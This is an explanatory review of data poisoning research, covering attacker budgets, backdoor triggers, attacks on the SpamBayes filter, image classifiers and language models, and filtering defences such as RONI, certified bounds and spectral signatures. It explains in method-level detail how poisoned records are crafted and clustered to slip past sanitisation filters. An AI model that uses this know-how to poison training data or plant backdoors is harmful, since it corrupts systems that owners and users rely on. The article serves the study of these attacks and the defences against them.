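# Data poisoning with few records: how small attacker budgets change trained models, and how well filtering stops them

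## How a few training records can change a model

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters records in a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker does not need access to the model. A record can be an email labeled "spam", a photograph with a caption, or a document in a language model's training text.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known data poisoning attack to 2006, when the target was software that generates signatures for detecting computer worms. It also lists a few incidents outside the laboratory. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay from Twitter in 2016 after users had poisoned it for less than 24 hours. On VirusTotal, a service that collects malware samples, a series of similar but not identical submissions caused a whole family of ransomware to be misclassified. Both systems kept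 learning from whatever users submitted, which made the attacks possible. NIST nonetheless considers poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world, because the attacker must control some part of the training process.

An attacker usually controls only a small part of the training data. The size of that part, called the attacker budget, can be given as a count of poisoned records or as a poisoning rate, which is their share of all training records. (For text, researchers often use the share of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes.) Ten poisoned records are 1% of a dataset of a thousand records, but 0.001% of a dataset of a million. If an attack's success depends on the rate, a larger dataset is safer because the attacker must plant more records, but it offers no such protection if success depends on the count. Both patterns occur. For instance, *Poisoning Attacks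 on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports working backdoors planted with 250 documents, which made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the largest language model in the study.

### Goals, triggers and backdoors

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 100 papers and sorts the attacks by goal. Indiscriminate poisoning makes the model worse on ordinary inputs; NIST calls it availability poisoning because it can make a system unusable. Targeted poisoning changes the output on one chosen input or a narrow class of inputs. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. To plant one, the attacker supplies records that pair the trigger with the desired answer, and the model learns the association. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*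 (Manoj and Blum, 2021) gives the example of an attacker who adds a small mark, such as a special character, to typical spam and labels it "not spam". A filter trained on these records still sorts normal mail correctly but lets through most spam that carries the mark.

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) describes an attacker's goals with two sets of inputs, those on which the attacker wants to change the model's behavior and those on which it should stay the same. For a backdoor, the first set is all natural inputs with the trigger added, and the second is the same inputs without it. The attack success rate is the share of triggered or targeted inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. A high rate means little if the model also misbehaves on all other inputs, because its owner will then notice.

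The number of poisoned records an attacker needs depends heavily on the goal. An indiscriminate attack has to change the predictions on a large share of all inputs. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) frames the problem as how an attacker with 1% of the training data might raise the test error by 10%. In label flipping, the attacker attaches wrong labels to records. According to NIST, degrading a model in general this way may take a large percentage of the data, whereas several mislabeled records can change the answer on a single target. For a subgroup of inputs, the number needed is proportional to the size of the subgroup. A backdoor also requires the attacker to get the trigger into the input when the model is in use. An attacker who cannot choose the labels typically needs more poisoned records.

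Ordinary accuracy tests reveal general damage to a model but may miss a backdoor, so defenders try to catch the poison earlier with a filter, which removes suspicious records before the model trains on them. Older papers call this sanitisation. A filter's recall is the share of poisoned records it removes, and its false positive rate is the share of clean records it removes. NIST notes that filters against backdoors work better when the attacker controls a relatively large fraction of the data, so attacks with small budgets are harder to filter out.

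### Gradients and batches

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A simple spam filter may have a few thousand, while a large language model has billions. Training starts from more or less arbitrary values. The training program runs a record through the formula, compares the output with the answer in the record, and computes a loss, a number that is large when the two differ. It then calculates, for every parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly, and the resulting list of numbers is the gradient. Moving all the parameters a small step against the gradient lowers the loss on that record, so each record acts like a push on the parameters, with a direction and a strength.

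Training programs usually average the gradients over a batch, often a hundred or so records, and take one step per batch. A lone poisoned record in a batch of 128 therefore supplies one of the 128 gradients being averaged, and its effect depends on the other 127. If those gradients push a parameter the opposite way, they cancel the poisoned record's contribution. If they are near zero for that parameter, the parameter moves a little in the poisoned record's direction, and moves again whenever another such record turns up.

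*Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) proposes that this averaging explains why neural networks learn general patterns even though they can memorise random data. Similar examples have similar gradients, which reinforce one another, so training favours changes that help many examples at once. The same mechanism also helps an attacker if the poisoned records resemble one another.

*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) measures how much the gradients of individual records agree by dividing the squared length of the average gradient by the average squared length of the individual gradients. The result is 1 when all the gradients are identical and 0 when they cancel completely. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) quotes a follow-up by Chatterjee and a co-author that found the connection between this agreement and what networks learn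 "complicated". It also observes that once a network classifies the regular examples correctly, their gradients shrink, and a small set of difficult examples strongly influences the overall gradient. Poisoned records may well belong to that set, since their answers go against the pattern of the rest.

In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) applied the same reasoning directly to poisoned records while designing a filter for image-text datasets. They found that, to a first approximation, the effect of a set of poisoned records depends on how often its pattern occurs and on whether the records' gradients reinforce or cancel one another.

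### Ten records that agree

We can calculate the effect of a few poisoned records on a model with a single parameter, m. Training minimises the squared distance between m and the records, so m ends at their mean. Suppose 1,000 clean records are scattered around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Even without an attacker, their mean typically differs from 0 by about 0.03, which is the standard error (1/√1000). An attacker then adds ten poisoned records, each five units from the centre.

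If all ten poisoned records lie at +5, they add 50 to the sum and move the mean by 50/1010, or about 0.05, which is one and a half times the standard error. If a coin toss puts each record at +5 or −5, they mostly cancel. A sum of k random signs typically has a size of √k, so the typical shift is 5 × √10/1010, or about 0.016. That is half the standard error, which is hard to tell from chance, and about a third of the shift from the consistent records. On the agreement measure, the consistent records score 1 and the random ones score 1/10 on average, and the square root of 1/10 is the same factor of about a third. With 100 poisoned records, the shift from consistent records would be ten times the typical shift from random ones.

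The mean is still a hard target, because every clean record pushes on m. With 100,000 clean records the ten consistent ones shift it by only 0.0005, and the attacker would need about 1,010 of them to get back to 0.05. Here the rate decides. (An attacker who only wants to match the standard error, which itself shrinks as data accumulate, has an easier time. The number needed is about √n/5 for n clean records: 6 among 1,000 and 63 among 100,000.)

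### A feature that only the attacker uses

Clean records do not influence every parameter. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, predicts a number by multiplying each feature of a record by a weight and adding up the products. It picks the weights that minimise the sum of the squared errors plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. The penalty keeps a weight small unless increasing it reduces the squared errors by more than it adds to the penalty.

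Suppose that one feature, say the presence of an odd word, has the value 1 in k poisoned records and 0 in every clean record. The attacker gives those k records the answer 1, and for simplicity their other features contribute nothing to the prediction. The part of the total that involves the word's weight w is then

k(1 − w)² + λw²

and it is smallest at w = k/(k + λ). With λ = 10, ten poisoned records produce a weight of 0.5 and a hundred produce 0.91. The number of clean records does not occur in the formula. In a clean record the feature is zero, so the gradient on w is zero as well, and a million such records leave w exactly where a thousand did.

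Manoj and Blum proved a more general version for classifiers. They assume that the clean data leave some feature unused and that the attacker's mark activates it. A learner that minimises its training error then acquires the backdoor once there are enough poisoned records. The number needed depends on the success rate the attacker wants, the tolerated chance of failure and the richness of the family of classifiers, but not on the number of clean records beyond a minimum. As Manoj and Blum point out, the poisoned records can therefore be a vanishing share of the data.

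They also define a memorisation capacity, which is the number of separate sets of inputs, all irrelevant to the clean data, to which a classifier could assign any labels without losing accuracy on clean inputs. The backdoor uses this capacity. If it is zero for the marks available to the attacker, no attack can meet their conditions for success. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates this result.

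However, the independence from dataset size depends on how the penalty is written. Many programs minimise the average loss per record rather than the sum, and add a fixed penalty ρw² to that average. With N records in total, this is equivalent to setting λ = ρN, so the weight becomes k/(k + ρN). If ρ = 0.01, ten poisoned records produce a weight of 0.5 in a dataset of 1,000 records, but only about 0.01 in a dataset of 100,000. Dividing top and bottom by N gives r/(r + ρ), where r is the poisoning rate, so the weight now depends on the rate rather than the count. Adding clean records therefore dilutes the poison, even though none of them contains the odd word.

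In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) analysed a model of this second type, in which each record involves a single feature. For a feature that appears in no clean record, their solution has the same form, with an effective penalty that grows with the number of records per feature. A fixed number of poisoned records on one feature therefore gradually loses its effect as data accumulate if the number of features stays the same, but keeps its effect if the number of features grows in proportion to the data.

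A theorem in the same paper covers poison that clean data counteract. If the loss on clean data has a smooth minimum and curves upward from it in every direction, a small poisoning rate ε shifts the parameters in proportion to ε and generally raises the clean loss in proportion to ε². Cutting the rate to a tenth then cuts the shift to a tenth and the damage to a hundredth. The odd word doesn't meet the curvature condition because, apart from the penalty, the clean loss doesn't change with the word's weight. Language models need not follow this scaling either. In the training runs of Halder and colleagues, the damage grew roughly as a non-integer power of the rate.

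The number of poisoned records an attack needs, whether on a spam filter or a language model, therefore depends partly on how clean records affect the parameters the poison changes. If clean records push those parameters the other way, the attacker has to add more poisoned records as the number of clean ones grows. If the clean records' gradients on those parameters are zero or close to it, a fixed number of poisoned records may be enough, subject to the penalty. Real cases are often mixed. A trigger can occasionally appear in clean text. A neural network also has no separate weight for each cue, so training on clean records can disturb a planted association even if none of them contains the trigger.

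The number of poisoned records is only a rough measure of an attack, since records differ in strength. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on instruction-following language models, kept the budget at ten poisoned examples and varied how many times each one mentioned the attacker's chosen entity. When the target was one fixed entity, the attack success rate averaged 26.0% over 12 models with one mention per example and 57.7% with five. When the target was a whole category, the rates were somewhat lower, at 21.1% and 50.4%, as one would expect when the poisoned records agree less closely.

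### Random errors and consistent errors

Neural networks can learn from data with mostly wrong labels, provided the errors are random. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added randomly labelled ones. One of their networks still classified 91% of test images correctly on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 100 randomly labelled images added for each correctly labelled one. Accuracy was about 85% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 10 added per correctly labelled image. On the much harder ImageNet, with 5 added, the right answer was among the network's first five guesses about 70% of the time.

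Counting labels partly explains this. MNIST has ten classes, so among 100 random labels for images of one digit, about ten are correct by chance. Adding one deliberately correct label gives the correct class about eleven, while each of the nine wrong classes gets about ten. This lead is tiny, but it consistently favours the correct class. Rolnick and colleagues suggested that, within a batch, the gradients from random labels roughly cancel while those from the correct labels add up.

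Their further tests fit that explanation. Increasing the batch size from 32 images to as many as 256 made a network more robust. When they simulated an infinitely large batch by replacing the noisy labels with their average effect on the loss, accuracy no longer fell as α rose. The noise had made the useful gradient smaller without changing its direction. However, a network needed more clean labels as the noise increased. To reach 90% accuracy, it needed 2,000 at α = 10 and 10,000 at α = 50.

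An attacker has no reason to scatter errors in this way. The correct class led eleven to ten only because the wrong labels were spread over nine classes. Two more labels for any one wrong class would put that class ahead, twelve to eleven. Rolnick and colleagues tested a milder form of this at α = 20 by skewing the noise towards particular wrong classes, and accuracy held up until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the correct one. They stressed that their noise was not adversarial. Their networks were also trained on correct labels for every class of image on which they were tested. A trigger that occurs in no clean image has no correct labels to outweigh the wrong ones, and accuracy on clean test images would not reveal its effect.

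Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, compared the effects of random and consistent errors by training small language models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random. In the other, all the errors for a given type of problem followed a single false rule. The score was the probability a model gave the correct solution, divided by the total probability it gave that solution and every wrong one the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. Models with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% with random errors and 48.8% with consistent ones; Krestnikov attributes the small shortfall below 50% to the length of the solutions. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion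 parameters showed the same pattern on a related set of problems, scoring 54.5 to 56.8% with random errors and 49.3 to 50.7% with consistent ones.

Krestnikov worked alone on models far below commercial size, and withdrew three claims from an earlier version after better controls. On the main set of problems, models with fewer than 86 million parameters showed no preference for correct solutions, even against random errors. When a consistent false rule corrupted only the first multiplication in each solution, the model with 86 million parameters preferred the correct answers 55.6% of the time. In all the other tests with a single false rule, training alone did not remove the error.

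Half the solutions in these collections were wrong, a larger share than a small attacker could achieve. When Krestnikov made the consistent errors more common than correct solutions, the models came to favor the errors. With 60% wrong solutions, they preferred the false one in 72% of pairs, and with 80%, they preferred it in 90%. Ten poisoned records that directly contradicted thousands of clean ones would be unlikely to change a model's preference, so a small attacker does better with a cue that the clean records lack.

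## Spam filters trained on an attacker's mail

Anyone with an email address can contribute training data to a spam filter that learns from incoming mail. SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads by 2008, learned this way, and an organisation could retrain it every week on everyone's mail to keep up with new spam. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked SpamBayes through this retraining.

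The attacker could write the body of an email but not its header, and every attack email entered the training set correctly labelled as spam. The attack aimed to make SpamBayes misclassify legitimate mail, known as ham. Users who keep finding legitimate mail in the spam folder may switch the filter off, and then they see all the spam. In a narrower version, a company bidding for a contract stops a competitor's bid from reaching the client.

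### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes splits an email into tokens, which are mostly words, and gives each one a score between 0 (typical of ham) and 1 (typical of spam). The raw score of a word w compares how common it is in the two kinds of training mail:

P(w) = (share of spam containing w) / (share of spam containing w + share of ham containing w)

This ratio is unreliable for a word that few emails contain, so SpamBayes blends it with a default value x:

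f(w) = (s·x + N(w)·P(w)) / (s + N(w))

Here N(w) is the number of training emails that contain the word w, and s sets how much evidence it takes to move the word's score away from the default. It has the same function as the penalty λ in ridge regression.

To judge a new email, SpamBayes takes up to 150 tokens whose scores are furthest from 0.5, ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines their scores into one score for the email using Fisher's method, a standard way to pool independent significance tests. By default, it labels the email "ham" if the score is 0.15 or less, "spam" if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise. For ham, "unsure" is nearly as bad as "spam", because many users' mail programs move those messages out of the inbox too.

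### Emails full of ordinary words

If the attacker sends spam containing words common in ordinary email, those words become more common in spam and their scores rise. Adding a word to an attack email doesn't change the score of any other word, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of an email that contains it. The attacker therefore does best by including as many words as possible, which Nelson and colleagues called the dictionary attack. One version used an English dictionary of 98,568 words. Another used the 90,000 top-ranked words from Usenet, a network of discussion groups, and so added slang and common misspellings.

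The effect on a word depends on how often clean mail contains it. Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham emails, and the attacker adds 101 emails that each contain every word. Leaving out the blending with x, the scores of three invented words change as follows:

| Clean ham containing the word | Clean spam containing it | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.83 |
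| 100 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.35 |

The rarest word changes from evidence for ham to evidence for spam. The second word's score moves into the range that SpamBayes ignores, so the word no longer helps to identify ham. The common word's score hardly changes.

The poisoning rate matters for all three words. In a mailbox ten times as large, with the same word frequencies, 101 attack emails would raise the first word's score only to 0.38, and the attacker would need 1,010 to reach 0.83. But a word that occurs in no clean training email behaves like the odd word in the ridge regression example. Its score after k attack emails is (s·x + k)/(s + k), regardless of mailbox size. A name that first appears in next week's mail could be such a word.

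Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on a public collection of 92,189 emails, made up of mail from the energy company Enron and added spam. They trained SpamBayes on 10,000 of these emails, half of them spam, and measured its errors on held-out emails. With 101 attack emails, or 1% of the training set, the Usenet version caused SpamBayes to misclassify 36% of legitimate email. The plain dictionary version did less damage, but they judged that most users would still gain nothing from keeping the filter. A simulated attack that included every possible word soon made SpamBayes label all legitimate email as spam. The attacks barely changed how it classified spam.

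An attack that makes up 1% of the messages makes up a much larger share of the training text, because each attack email is very long. At 204 attack emails, or 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the original training set, so about 86% of all training tokens came from the attack. Nelson and colleagues noted this and expected an attack with fewer tokens to be harder to detect.

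### Blocking one particular email

The targeted version, which Nelson and colleagues called the focused attack, needs fewer words. The attacker guesses which words a particular future email will contain, such as the names of a competitor's products and employees, and sends spam that includes them. They picked 20 ham emails as targets and simulated an attacker who guessed each word of the target with a fixed probability. The mailbox held 5,000 emails, half of them spam.

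With 300 attack emails (6% of the mailbox, although the paper gives 16%), an attacker who guessed only 30% of the words changed the classification of 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker kept the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, SpamBayes misclassified the target 32% of the time. The attack can work even if the attacker misses many words, because the scores of guessed words rise a lot while the scores of the others fall only slightly. Those scores fall because the attack adds spam emails without the missed words, making them a little less common in spam.

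The focused attack needed more emails to affect its one target email than the dictionary attack needed to wreck the whole filter. The two attacks are hard to compare, however, because a focused attack email contains only a small fraction of the words in a dictionary attack email.

### Testing each email before training on it

Nelson and colleagues also proposed a filter for the training data, Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. Rather than ask whether an email looks strange, RONI measures whether training on it does harm. For each candidate email, the procedure is as follows:

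1. Draw 20 emails at random from the existing pool as a small training set, and 50 others for testing.
2. Train SpamBayes on the 20 emails and count its errors on the 50.
3. Train it again on the same 20 plus the candidate, and count the errors again.
4. Repeat with new random draws until there are five comparisons, and average the change in errors.
5. Reject the candidate if it makes the results much worse.

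In an experiment they called preliminary, Nelson and colleagues tested RONI on 120 ordinary spam emails and seven variants of the dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. RONI caught every attack email and rejected no ordinary spam. On average, training on an attack email made SpamBayes correctly classify at least 6.8 fewer of the roughly 25 ham emails in a test set, while training on an ordinary spam email reduced the number by at most 4.4. Any cut-off between those two values separates the groups.

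The effect of a single email is easy to see in a training set this small. A word that appears in one of ten ham emails and none of ten spam emails has a raw score of 0. One dictionary email raises that score to 0.48, inside the band SpamBayes ignores, and does the same to every other word with those counts. In the full mailbox, one such email would have almost no effect. It would raise the score of the first word in the table from 0.09 to 0.13, and SpamBayes would still treat that word as good evidence for ham.

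RONI failed against the focused attack. The attack emails make the filter worse at classifying one future email, which isn't in the pool, so results on the 50 test emails look normal. For the same reason, a test like this would usually miss a backdoor.

Testing emails one at a time can also miss harm that many of them do together. An email's classification changes only when its score crosses a threshold, and one training email may not move any score that far. Adding a single attack email to the full mailbox raises the first word's score from 0.09 to 0.13. If all 101 are already in the training set, removing one lowers it from 0.835 to 0.833. A filter that compared results with and without each email would find almost no effect either way, although the 101 emails together raise the word's score from 0.09 to 0.83. RONI's small training sets solve this problem for dictionary emails, each of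 which does a lot of damage on its own. But in the same test, adding an ordinary spam email can reduce the number of ham emails classified correctly by up to 4.4. If an attack used many emails that each did less damage than that, rejecting them would mean rejecting ordinary mail as well.

RONI also works less well when the pool already contains attack emails. If they make up 5% of the pool, about 64% of random sets of 20 will contain at least one. SpamBayes then performs badly before the candidate is added, so the candidate's own effect looks smaller. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* therefore treats RONI as a defence that depends on trusted data.

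On the SpamBayes mailing list, Justin Mason suggested implementing RONI against the less targeted attack. Van Gasse (2008, *interesting paper*) replied that he was probably already doing something like it by intuition whenever he trained the filter by hand.

As another defence, Nelson and colleagues left the attack emails in the training set and changed the thresholds. Since the dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and ham, new thresholds might still separate them. They trained SpamBayes on half the data and used its scores on the other half to set the thresholds. SpamBayes then no longer classified ham as spam, and it marked only a moderate amount of ham as unsure. However, it also marked nearly all spam as unsure, even when attack emails were just 1% of the mailbox.

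### Outlier filters and a limit on the damage

An outlier filter removes records that lie far from the rest. It relies on poisoned records looking different from clean ones, so it does not need to measure harm. It would easily catch the dictionary emails, since few genuine emails contain 90,000 different words. But an attacker who knows about the filter can choose less conspicuous records.

A defence that stops every attack its designers tried can still fail against a new one, so Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, looked for an upper limit on the damage any attack could do to a given filter. Their classifier was a support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary. Its loss on a record is zero if the record lies on the correct side of the boundary by a sufficient margin, and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall.

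The study examines two simple filters together, both of which start from the centroid of each class, the average position of its records. The sphere filter removes a record that lies too far from the centroid of its labelled class in any direction. The slab filter measures distance only along the line joining the two centroids. The attacker knows the clean data and the defence, and adds poisoned records equal to a fraction ε of the clean ones.

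To find the limit, Steinhardt and colleagues reasoned from the training loss. If the dataset is large enough and the model suitably restrained, its average loss on new data is close to its average loss on the clean training data. Adding the losses on the poisoned records can only increase the total, because no loss is negative. The defender trains by choosing the parameters, θ, that minimise this total. For any fixed θ, the attacker can do no better than place every poisoned record at the one position, among those the filter allows, where the loss is largest. This gives

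U(θ) = average loss on clean data + ε × (largest loss on any record that passes the filter)

For any θ, U(θ) is an upper limit on the training loss the attacker can force, and so approximately on the test loss. The smallest U(θ) gives the tightest limit. Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.03 on clean data and a loss of at most 2 on any record that passes the filter. Then 3% poison cannot push the training loss above 0.03 + 0.03 × 2, or 0.09. If the filter lets through records on which the model's loss is 20, the limit rises to 0.63, which is too high to be much use.

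An algorithm searches for a good θ by repeatedly finding the worst permitted record for the current model and then adjusting the model. The records it finds form an attack, and comparing the damage from that attack with the limit shows how close the limit is to what an attacker can achieve. If the poison cannot influence the filter, the damage and the limit approach each other as the algorithm runs longer.

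The limit also assumes that the filter keeps the clean records that matter to the model, and that the loss function is convex, so training can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. The loss functions of neural networks aren't convex. Computing the limit also requires a clean dataset, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommended it for comparing defences at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a system in use.

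They tested four datasets. MNIST-1-7 has 13,007 images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7, and Dogfish has 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. The Enron set contains 4,137 emails, and IMDB contains 25,000 film reviews labelled as positive or negative. In one set of tests the filter used the true centroids, which a real defender wouldn't know. In the other it estimated them from the training data, poison included. Their reported test errors were:

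| Dataset | Centroids | Poison added (ε) | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | true | up to 30% | 1% | at most 4% |
| Dogfish | true | up to 30% | 1% | at most 4% |
| IMDB | true | 3% | 12% | 23% |
| MNIST-1-7 | estimated | 30% | 1% | 40% |
| Dogfish | estimated | 30% | 1% | 22% |

For the image datasets with true centroids, the "after" figures are the worst results from the attacks tested. The calculated limits, which also cover untried attacks, were 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish. The text datasets were much easier to attack, and they had a wide gap between the calculated limit and the best attack's result.

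On IMDB, adding 3% poisoned data, or 750 reviews, nearly doubled the error even though the filter knew the true centroids. Steinhardt and colleagues attributed this to the number of features. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, many of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive, and each adds another way for a review to vary without looking unusual. The average positive and negative reviews are also close together compared with the spread of individual reviews. To keep the clean reviews, the filter must allow for all this variation, which lets an attacker add harmful reviews that pass the filter.

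The bottom two rows have a different cause. When the filter estimates a centroid from poisoned data, the poison pulls the centroid towards itself. Suppose half of the clean records belong to each class and the attacker puts all the poison at one point in one class. With ε = 3%, the poison makes up 5.7% of that class, so the centroid moves 5.7% of the way towards it. With ε = 30%, it moves 37.5% of the way. The poison is then much closer to the estimated centroid of its class, and the direction of the slab also changes, so the filter accepts records it would otherwise have rejected. Estimated centroids were less of a problem against attackers with small budgets, and Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify that both image datasets were resilient up to ε = 5%.

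### Poisoned records that keep each other company

In the 2017 experiments on MNIST-1-7, the attack could put its records anywhere, but most ended up near a single point at the edge of what the filter allowed. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang deliberately used such clusters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, released in 2018 and later published in *Machine Learning*. They considered five filters, including the sphere and slab filters. A third, the nearest-neighbour filter, removes records that are far from their nearest neighbours. A loss filter trains a model on all the records and then drops those it fits badly. The fifth uses singular-value decomposition, which finds the main directions in which a dataset varies, and drops records that lie mostly outside them.

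*Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* reports attacks that got past filters and raised test error by adding 3% poisoned data. Error rose from 3% to 24% on Enron, with about 124 poisoned emails, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB, with about 750 poisoned reviews. The same filters defeated older attacks that weren't designed to evade them. The new attacks kept the poisoned records close together and searched only among records likely to pass the filters.

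A nearest-neighbour filter flags isolated records, but poisoned records in a tight group are close to one another. Clean emails differ from one another in thousands of words and may be much further apart, so the poison can look more normal than the clean data. A filter that checks the distance to the five nearest neighbours will pass any six identical records, whether the dataset has a thousand records or a million. Removing exact duplicates would catch identical copies but not slightly varied ones, and ordinary mail also contains many near-copies, such as newsletters and mass-mailed spam.

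A distance filter has a different weakness in that it checks each record separately. If one record lies just inside the permitted radius and passes, a hundred near-identical ones will pass too. Their gradients add up, so they do much more damage than a hundred records scattered at the same distance, which would also pass.

Agreement among the poisoned records can weaken the remaining filters too. A large enough cluster may produce one of the main directions that singular-value decomposition finds, which makes the poison look like normal data. (Spectral filters, developed against backdoors in image classifiers, treat such a direction as suspicious.) A loss filter has a similar problem because its model has already trained on the poison. In the 2017 experiments, Steinhardt and colleagues found that models fitted the poisoned records almost perfectly except when there were very few of them.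 A record that the model fits well has a low loss, so the filter keeps it.

### Later tests of such filters

These early experiments used simple classifiers, and most of their attacks aimed to cause general damage. Later researchers tried outlier filters on neural networks, with mixed results. *Witches' Brew* (2020) describes a targeted attack on image classifiers and tests an outlier filter on CIFAR-10 with a 4% poisoning budget. When the filter removed 500 images, an average of 248 were poisoned, compared with 200 for random removal. The random figure implies that the filter searched 5,000 images, 2,000 of them poisoned, so its recall was about 12% and its false positive rate about 8%. Removing 1,000 images raised the false positive rate to 18% and the recall to 23%, which still left more than three-quarters of the poisoned images in place.

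*Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports nearly the opposite. It tests four filters against Beta Poisoning, a known attack, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Two of them, including one that applies a distance threshold, removed all of the poison and no clean records on both datasets. A filter based on clustering did the same on MNIST and nearly as well on CIFAR-10, while the fourth removed more clean records. So a simple distance test can be enough if the poison has a known pattern. But the defenders designed these filters for the attack they faced, and the scores don't measure how well the filters would work against an attacker who designed the poison to evade them, as Koh, Steinhardt and Liang did.

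In their survey, Cinà and colleagues found that researchers had used sanitisation successfully against many kinds of attack, sometimes by looking for outliers in a neural network's internal features instead of the raw data. They also listed three kinds that nobody had yet stopped this way. The first was indiscriminate poisoning in which the attacker leaves the labels correct and optimises the records by predicting how the model will train on them. The second was backdoors optimised in the same way, and the third was backdoors whose trigger is an ordinary object or attribute that could appear in clean images.

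## Planted patterns in image classifiers and the spectral filter

A spam filter's owner soon notices when legitimate mail goes missing. In 2017, researchers began planting backdoors in image classifiers. These are harder to notice because they leave accuracy on ordinary images intact. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) started with the handwritten digits of MNIST. They copied some of the training images, lit up one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, and labelled the copies as a different digit. They had checked that this corner is dark in every clean image, so the lit pixel was a feature that only the poisoned records used, like the odd word in the ridge regression example.

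Gu and colleagues tried all 90 ways of relabelling one digit as another. Error on clean test images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, while more than 99.9% of images with the lit pixel received the attacker's label. In a second experiment, on photographs of US traffic signs, they added a small sticker to images of stop signs and labelled these images as speed limits. Depending on the sticker, the trained networks classified 90 to 94% of marked stop signs as speed limits. One network also classified a real stop sign near the researchers' office as a speed limit after they attached a yellow Post-it note to it.

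The budget in these experiments was large. The attacker in *BadNets* trains the network for a customer, so they can poison as much of the data as necessary and change the training settings. On MNIST, the attack succeeded when marked images made up 10% of the training data, or thousands of images.

### Five photographs among 600,000

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the network nor its training data and can only add a few labelled images. The attacker wanted a face recognition system to mistake an intruder for a particular person. The dataset held about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people.

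In the simplest version, a single photograph triggered the backdoor. The attacker added five copies of it to the training data, each with slight random noise and labeled with another person's name. In all ten repetitions of the experiment, the trained network gave that name to the photograph and to all 20 new noisy copies. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% for a network trained without poison.

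A backdoor that works for any face needs more images. With 57 training images of people in digitally added purple sunglasses, about 90% of faces wearing the same sunglasses received the attacker's label. The attack worked about as well when the sunglasses in the training images were barely visible, as long as they were at full strength in the images used to trigger the backdoor. Faint black-framed reading glasses were much less effective. With 57 images, a large pair succeeded only 7% of the time. Chen and colleagues needed about ten times as many poisoned images to match the sunglasses, and with 577, every pair they tested succeeded more than 90% of the time. They suggested that the sunglasses are easier to learn because they cover more of the face.

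The number of poisoned images needed also depended on how the defender trained the network. When Chen and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a network that already recognised faces, 11 images blended with a pattern of random noise were enough for 99.9% success. A fainter cartoon pattern needed 1,154 images to reach 93%.

Fifty-seven images are about 0.01% of 600,000, but all of them carry one person's name. The average person in the dataset had fewer than 500 images, so the poison would make up about a tenth of the images with that name. Each pass through the training data drew 90 images per person, so about ten of that person's would be poisoned. The five noisy copies would make up about 1% of the images with that name, or roughly one image per pass.

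Chen and colleagues tried to filter out two kinds of poison, the noisy copies and the faint glasses, by removing the 5% of training images furthest from the average image, but this removed none of the poisoned images.

### Looking for the mark inside the network

Photographs with the same label differ in lighting, background and pose, which change an image much more than a small mark does. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, therefore looked for the poison inside the trained network. Each layer of a neural network turns the image into a new list of numbers, called a representation. Training makes the features that determine the label more prominent in the later layers, and in a poisoned image that feature is the mark.

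Their filter works as follows:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. Take all the training images with one label and record their representations from one of the last layers.
3. Subtract the average representation from each.
4. Find the direction in which the results vary most.
5. Score each image by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
6. Remove the images with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned images the attacker might have added.
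7. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network from scratch on the remaining images.

The defender has to guess the attacker's maximum budget, but does not need to know the trigger, the target label or which images are clean. The margin in step 6 also means losing some clean data. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images for each of its ten labels. A defender who expects up to 250 poisoned images removes 375 images from every label, so even if the filter catches all 250, it also removes 3,500 clean images, or 7% of the training set.

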